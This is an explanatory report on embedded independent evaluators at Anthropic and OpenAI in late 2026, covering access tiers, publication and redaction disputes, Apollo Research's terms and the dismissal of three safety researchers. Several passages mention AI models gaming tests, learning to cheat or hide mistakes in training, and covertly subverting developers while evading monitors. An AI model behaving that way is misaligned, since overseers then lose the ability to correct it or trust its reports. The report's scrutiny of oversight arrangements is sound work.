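| FRONTIER Act, IVO (July bill) | Commerce Department licence | Adequate plan, independence from the industry | Developer | Yes | Summary and redacted report |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government | Unclear | Government | Yes, on site | Unclear |

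## Evaluators working inside the companies, September to December 2026

METR and Redwood Research needed three visits to OpenAI to get a nearly complete set of transcripts from the Hugging Face attack, because they could not search the company's systems themselves. An evaluator with a desk in the building and an employee's login could have searched for them directly. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outsiders work this way as "embedded evaluators". The companies and the evaluators spent the autumn negotiating what the promise meant. By December, METR's team at Anthropic seemed to be the only one with close to an employee's access.

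### The September promises and the White House accord

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower development of advanced models in an essay on 12 September, after researchers had left his company and warned about the dangers of AI. He pledged to bring independent evaluators into Anthropic and, according to Reuters, said they should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar pledge the same day, promising "employee-like access". A few days later, OpenAI added that evaluators should have "editorial independence".

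These phrases are vague. A salesperson at an AI company may see very little of its unreleased models, and even a safety researcher can't necessarily look at every project. Anthropic was somewhat more specific. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, its evaluators could observe training, speak with staff and examine how the company builds and deploys its models. OpenAI said developers and assessors should agree on scope and access before testing starts. That makes the work easier to plan, but an evaluator who notices something odd might have to renegotiate the contract before looking into it, which an employee usually wouldn't have to do.

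On 29 September President Trump and leading AI executives signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Independent evaluation is one of the accord's four safety measures, but the text has no rules on how to do it. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and no company seems to face a penalty for ignoring it.

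The accord requires much less than Amodei and Altman had promised. A developer could arguably comply by hiring an accountancy firm to look at its procedures once a year. This difference became important in November, when OpenAI presented its agreements with evaluators as part of its commitments under the accord and, as thezvi noticed, did not mention Altman's pledge.

### The conditions evaluators wanted

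Evaluators published their own minimum conditions in an open letter in September 2026. More than 200 researchers signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI. They asked for independent control of findings, broad access to the companies and protection from retaliation. They also argued that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant business with the company it assesses.

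METR published more detailed conditions on 14 October, the day before Anthropic announced its agreement with METR. It wanted developers to allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. METR's proposal covers three subjects:

- whether a developer's internal incidents point to a wider problem, and whether training may be hiding evidence of worse behaviour
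- whether the AI agents a developer uses internally could do serious harm without anyone catching them
- how much AI is speeding up the developer's own research

According to Mother Jones, METR said evaluators running experiments on unreleased models would ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. This defines "employee-like" better than either company did in September, because it compares the evaluator with someone doing the same job.

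In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) worried that people were already talking about "verifying" and "auditing" before the science was ready for either. Cotra had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack for METR but was writing in a personal capacity. She pointed out that developers don't make standardised safety claims that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute. Researchers also have no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, and a model may do well on a test only because its training taught it to game tests of that kind.

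If Cotra is right, a contract that lets an evaluator publish its conclusions but not its evidence would deny the public much of the information it needs.

### The dispute over publication

In mid-October, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had been seeking significant control over what embedded evaluators could publish. Two people familiar with the talks said that as of 5 October, about three weeks after Amodei had promised the opposite, both companies still wanted strict editorial control. By 8 October, Anthropic had apparently become more flexible with some evaluators.

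The companies worried that evaluators' staff would carry trade secrets to rivals. They discussed having employees watch the embedded teams at work, and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The first measure would make employees less likely to tell evaluators about a serious problem, because a colleague would be listening. The second, if it applied to whole organisations, would leave nobody well placed to compare developers. METR had agreements with both companies by mid-November, so the second measure probably applies to individual researchers, if the companies adopted it at all.

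Evaluators may also need to discuss trade secrets. Suppose a developer finds a training method that makes its models much better at research but also teaches them to hide their mistakes. The method would be valuable to a competitor, but evaluators who left it out of their report could not explain why the models had become more dangerous.

Reuters saw one existing contract that can stop an evaluator from publishing confidential information in its reports without the company's consent. Technology companies routinely ask this of the firms they work with, and it is reasonable for a firm that installs accounting software. It restricts an embedded evaluator much more, because almost everything the evaluator would want to report starts out confidential.

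Anthropic replied that "significant control" did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their own methods, criteria, conclusions and publications. With new evaluators, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while they learned how its models worked and built a relationship with the company. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. Its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

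Neither reply really contradicts the Reuters report. Approving a new evaluator's report is editorial control, whatever the reason for it. A company that can redact confidential information may be able to remove most of the evidence, even without approving the text as a whole.

Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation group Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know they give something up in return for privileged access, even when nobody says so. The Hugging Face investigators had already admitted feeling this pressure during six days of work, and an embedded team that hopes to stay for years has more to lose.

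### Anthropic's three tiers

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun receiving employee-like access. Anthropic said it wanted to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. Reuters described three tiers of access that the company was also developing.

| Tier | What the evaluator sees | What it may publish | Who is in it |
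|---|---|---|---|
| First | Material for a narrow investigation | Only what Anthropic approves | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | Its findings, without approval; Anthropic can redact, and the evaluator can publicly challenge the redactions | Nobody named |
| Third | Access close to an employee's | Much the same as the second tier | METR |

Six METR employees have Anthropic laptops, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of the company's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic also encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment, according to UA.News.

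The team cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Most of these exclusions are unlikely to hurt its work, but some could matter. After a serious incident, a company's lawyers may direct the internal investigation, which can make parts of it privileged. The architecture could matter if a new design let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down, because developers rely on written reasoning to catch bad behaviour.

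Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can publicly question without revealing what was removed. Alexandre Boero (2026) wrote in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the company would not be able to silence the evaluators. That seems right about METR's conclusions, but it is less certain about METR's evidence, because some of it could be redacted.

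Anthropic's redactions removed most of the best evidence from METR's assessment of 5 November. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said work on the assessment had begun much earlier and was separate from the embedded scheme, according to ETV Bharat. The assessment's terms allowed Anthropic to redact anything non-public, so the embedded team should be able to publish more. But Anthropic cites information about computing and training as examples of commercially sensitive material that it can't share publicly. If the "narrowly defined" categories include those, a report by the embedded team on the same subject might lose much of the same evidence.

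Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place permanent inspectors inside the largest banks. The comparison fairly describes the daily work, though METR may have more freedom to publish, since bank examiners' reports usually stay confidential. But METR is at Anthropic by invitation, whereas bank examiners have a legal right to be there, so a bank cannot choose its examiners or decide to have none.

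### SecureBio and the first tier

SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. It had already published a pilot review of the previous report, and Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the current review.

Starting a new evaluator on a small job is sensible. But Anthropic has kept a right to approve the whole report, when a right to redact dangerous details would deal with the risk that a careless sentence about biology helps someone make a weapon. The approval right is hard to reconcile with Amodei's promise that evaluators would publish without editorial control. It also seems inconsistent with Anthropic's statement to Reuters that the evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish, since SecureBio was one of them.

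The prospect of promotion is another problem. An evaluator in the first tier wants to reach the second, and Anthropic decides whether it does, based partly on a report that Anthropic has to approve. This may not influence SecureBio, but readers cannot know what a less cautious review would have contained.

### Faculty's parent company

The first embedded evaluator Anthropic named was Accenture, the consulting company. Faculty, a London firm that has tested AI models for years and is now Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work. Its tasks include evaluating models, trying to break their safeguards and assessing whether the models behave as intended. When Anthropic announced the arrangement in September, it had not settled what Faculty could see or how Faculty would report its findings.

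Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group under a partnership they announced in December 2025. The signatories of the open letter objected to this kind of tie. Anthropic also pays Accenture directly for its evaluation work. If Faculty published a damning report on Claude, its parent, Accenture, might harm the joint business and lose the evaluation contract.

Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is probably too large to depend on Anthropic in this way. But Arthur Andersen didn't get most of its income from Enron either, and the danger was that it did not want to upset a valuable client.

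Anthropic has a reasonable defense for paying for the work. It said in its September announcement that it would fund the work itself because the work was important and urgent, and that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources, according to CNBC. No such pool existed, and waiting for one could have taken years. A large firm can also supply more people than the nonprofits. The joint business group is harder to defend, since Anthropic could have looked for a firm without one. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust what they report. Letting METR repeat some of Faculty's tests would be one way to earn that trust, as when the engineering colleges in Gujarat rechecked the pollution auditors.

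### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. thezvi thinks the company deserves some credit because nobody was forcing it to make them. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* gives more weight to political pressure, noting that California had just sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and what the state's attorney general described as dozens of other incidents. Both are partly right, since no law required the agreements but OpenAI had good reasons to want some outside scrutiny it could point to.

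The four assessments mostly concern how OpenAI's models behave during training and internal use. Depending on the task, OpenAI offers assessors some of the resources its own researchers use, such as source code, training data, monitoring systems, technical documents, conversations with staff and checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different points in its training).

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for doing well on tasks, which can also teach it to cheat. METR can sample checkpoints, records of the model's attempts and reports from OpenAI's monitors, and it sets its own priorities within that run. It had proposed a broader survey of misbehaviour, including an analysis of internal incidents, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was narrower. They have provisionally agreed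 that METR will also reassess OpenAI's monitoring, more broadly than it did in the summer, but have not settled the scope.

Starting with the largest run is sensible because problems there may affect OpenAI's most capable models, but METR will not learn whether that run was typical. METR has employee-like access at Anthropic but permission to study only one training run at OpenAI. This difference shows how much an evaluator's access depends on the developer rather than on the evaluator's reputation.

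Transluce will spend six weeks checking the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests, which are meant to show whether a model behaves as intended. It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow this with about eight weeks of work in early 2027, which would include information on how test results affect release decisions. That second stage could be more useful than the first, because good tests protect people only if the company acts on the results.

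Goodfire, by contrast, will use its tools for studying the inside of a model to help OpenAI monitor training runs and fix unwanted behaviour. The work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. thezvi thinks this looks a lot like contract work, which seems right. It may make the models safer, but it is closer to helping OpenAI build its safety systems than to checking them. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. The refusal suggests some independence, but OpenAI's recent interest in buying the company makes Goodfire a poor choice for reassuring sceptics.

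### Apollo Research's terms

Apollo Research published its terms in some detail, so they give the best picture of how one of OpenAI's agreements should work. A team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will assess whether a model could covertly work against its developers' intentions, which OpenAI and Apollo call subversion, and whether OpenAI would notice. There are four claims to check:

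1. Training did not give models an incentive for subversion.
2. Strong tests, including deliberate attempts to provoke subversion, do not bring it out.
3. Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
4. If a model reasoned its way towards subversion, OpenAI could detect the reasoning.

The first of Apollo's two reports will cover training incentives, and the second will cover the other three claims. The last claim matters most for the second report, because if a model can plan subversion without leaving detectable signs, a clean record of internal use is weak evidence that it never tried.

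In the first stage, Apollo gets selected models and checkpoints, some of them unreleased. It also gets relevant training data, test results, monitoring systems and records of behaviour that OpenAI has flagged. OpenAI provides researchers to explain the material and computing power for Apollo's own tests. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI can withhold information because of security risks, intellectual property or technical infeasibility.

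The most unusual terms cover Apollo's conversations with employees. OpenAI approves a list of staff whom Apollo may talk to. If someone else approaches Apollo, its team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo cannot publish information based on discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently.

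Suppose an engineer who is not on the list tells an Apollo researcher that someone switched off a monitor for two weeks during training. Apollo tells OpenAI about the contact, and the engineer then gives a full account, which Apollo can't publish yet. Apollo can look for a two-week gap in the monitoring records, and if it finds one, it no longer needs OpenAI to confirm the account. If the records are incomplete, it can ask OpenAI for an attestation. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

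If Apollo confirms the gap, OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential details from the report, including evidence for its conclusions. OpenAI cannot request a redaction simply because the finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how a redaction affects what readers can judge.

The attestation rule has a sensible purpose. Employees can be mistaken or know only part of a story, and a formal statement makes the company accountable if the statement turns out to be false. METR used written answers from Anthropic in a similar way in 2025. Apollo's right to report a refusal should also make OpenAI reluctant to refuse without a good reason.

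The weakness in this process is that OpenAI learns of an employee's approach before Apollo hears the details. An engineer reporting a problem with a manager's decision has to accept that the company may know who reported it. Apollo's terms therefore work poorly for employees who think the company is hiding something, though they work well for those explaining how a monitoring system works. METR, by contrast, could contact volunteers privately when it checked Anthropic's written answers in 2025.

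### How close this is to employee-like access

Many AI safety researchers thought OpenAI's agreements fell short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said the assessors had very narrow access and that only two of the four seemed to be really allowed to talk to employees. She argued that these conversations matter because they "help you find your blind spots". None of the four could read the company's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work.

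thezvi adds that these are short pilots, and that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which thezvi considers an evaluator's main job. Mother Jones reports that in many cases OpenAI also approves each member of an assessor's team. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, but OpenAI's and the assessors' own announcements support much of its criticism.

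OpenAI told NPR that there were no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors could ask to speak to staff not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, said the company was giving deep access to the tools and models that mattered most for the safety claims under review.

The critics are right that the agreements fall short of what Altman described. An employee who could talk only to approved colleagues and had no access to the company's messages would find it difficult to do an ordinary job. But the agreements are a large improvement on earlier outside testing. Apollo has four months, about four times the minimum that Charnock and colleagues proposed for their lowest level of access, and can work with unreleased checkpoints and training data.

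The missing Slack access matters more for some questions than for others. Apollo will get better evidence from the training data than from staff messages about whether training rewarded a model for hiding its mistakes. But an evaluator would probably need the messages to learn whether managers ignored a warning. OpenAI's agreements cover the first kind of question and largely leave out the second, so the public may learn a good deal about the models and much less about the company.

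The main terms of the agreements compare as follows.

| Agreement | Access | Contact with staff | Payment | Publication and redactions | Planned length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal systems, except customer data, privileged material and architecture | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | None | No veto; narrow redactions that METR can challenge publicly | Unclear |
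| SecureBio at Anthropic | Material for reviewing one chapter of a risk report | Unclear | Unclear | Anthropic must approve | One review, then possibly more |
| Faculty at Anthropic | More limited than METR's | Unclear | Anthropic pays | More limited than METR's | Unclear |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring | Approved staff; others only after telling OpenAI | Unclear | Two reports; OpenAI can ask to redact confidential details | Four months |
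| METR at OpenAI | Checkpoints and records from one training run | Unclear | None | Unclear | Unclear |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Selected models, alignment tests and results | Researchers OpenAI has approved | Unclear | Nothing on models used only internally | Six weeks, then about eight more |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Internal workings of models during training | Works with OpenAI's researchers | Unclear | Some findings; OpenAI's staff are the main audience | Unclear |

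It is unclear whether either developer can end any of these agreements early. OpenAI may not need to, because a pilot that lasts weeks or months ends on its own, and the company can decline to offer another. An evaluator that wants a longer second visit has to consider this when writing up the first. Anthropic's arrangement with METR looks more permanent, but no law obliges Anthropic to continue it. California has asked for advice on putting evaluators on site at frontier developers, and a legal duty to host them would make their access less dependent on the developers' willingness.

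### Three dismissals at OpenAI

CNBC reported in October that OpenAI had dismissed three employees while it was still negotiating with the assessors. A company spokesperson said the employees had violated its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. According to thezvi, all three were safety researchers who had been closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face attack.

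Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to him and to third parties. He thought this fear would lead OpenAI to cut corners on safety in private. OpenAI disputed this description and said it remained committed to embedding outside assessors and working closely with independent safety organisations.

Both accounts may be true, since an employee could break a confidentiality rule by telling an evaluator too much. Outsiders can't judge whether the dismissals were fair, because it is unclear what information the three had handled or who received it. Balesni has a grievance, and what he says about his colleagues' fears is second-hand.

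But employees considering whether to speak to Apollo don't know whether the dismissals were fair either. They know that three colleagues who worked with outside evaluators lost their jobs, and that OpenAI will find out if they approach Apollo without being on the list. OpenAI could make this less intimidating by publishing a plain rule on what staff may tell an embedded evaluator and promising not to punish anyone who follows it. The open letter's demand for protection from retaliation would then benefit employees as well as evaluators.

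Balesni wrote again after OpenAI announced the four agreements. He said that in his last week at the company, he had watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access. He said he had asked colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already publicly promised employee-like access, and that nobody had a good answer. According to thezvi, all three former employees regard the November agreements as a retreat from that promise.

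### First results and other developers

No report from an embedded team appears to have come out by early December. METR's November assessment of Anthropic came from the earlier project, and OpenAI's agreements were only a few weeks old. If Apollo started as soon as OpenAI announced the agreements, its four months would end in mid-March 2027. Transluce could finish its first six weeks around the new year.

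Anthropic and OpenAI appear to be the only developers with embedded evaluators so far. Anthropic was in early discussions with several more organisations, including Hugging Face. METR has previously run pilot risk assessments with Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, but did not place a permanent team inside those companies. Google, Meta and xAI signed the White House accord, and the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside auditors. They could probably meet that deadline without embedding auditors in their offices.

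If other developers did want embedded teams, they might have trouble finding enough people. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC, and six of them are already at Anthropic. Teams of the same size at OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI would bring the total to 30, leaving METR with few people for anything else. It takes time to find researchers who can judge a frontier model, and the developers are trying to hire the same people. Money is not the immediate obstacle, since the commitments METR announced in August are about five times the $13.6 million it received in 2024.
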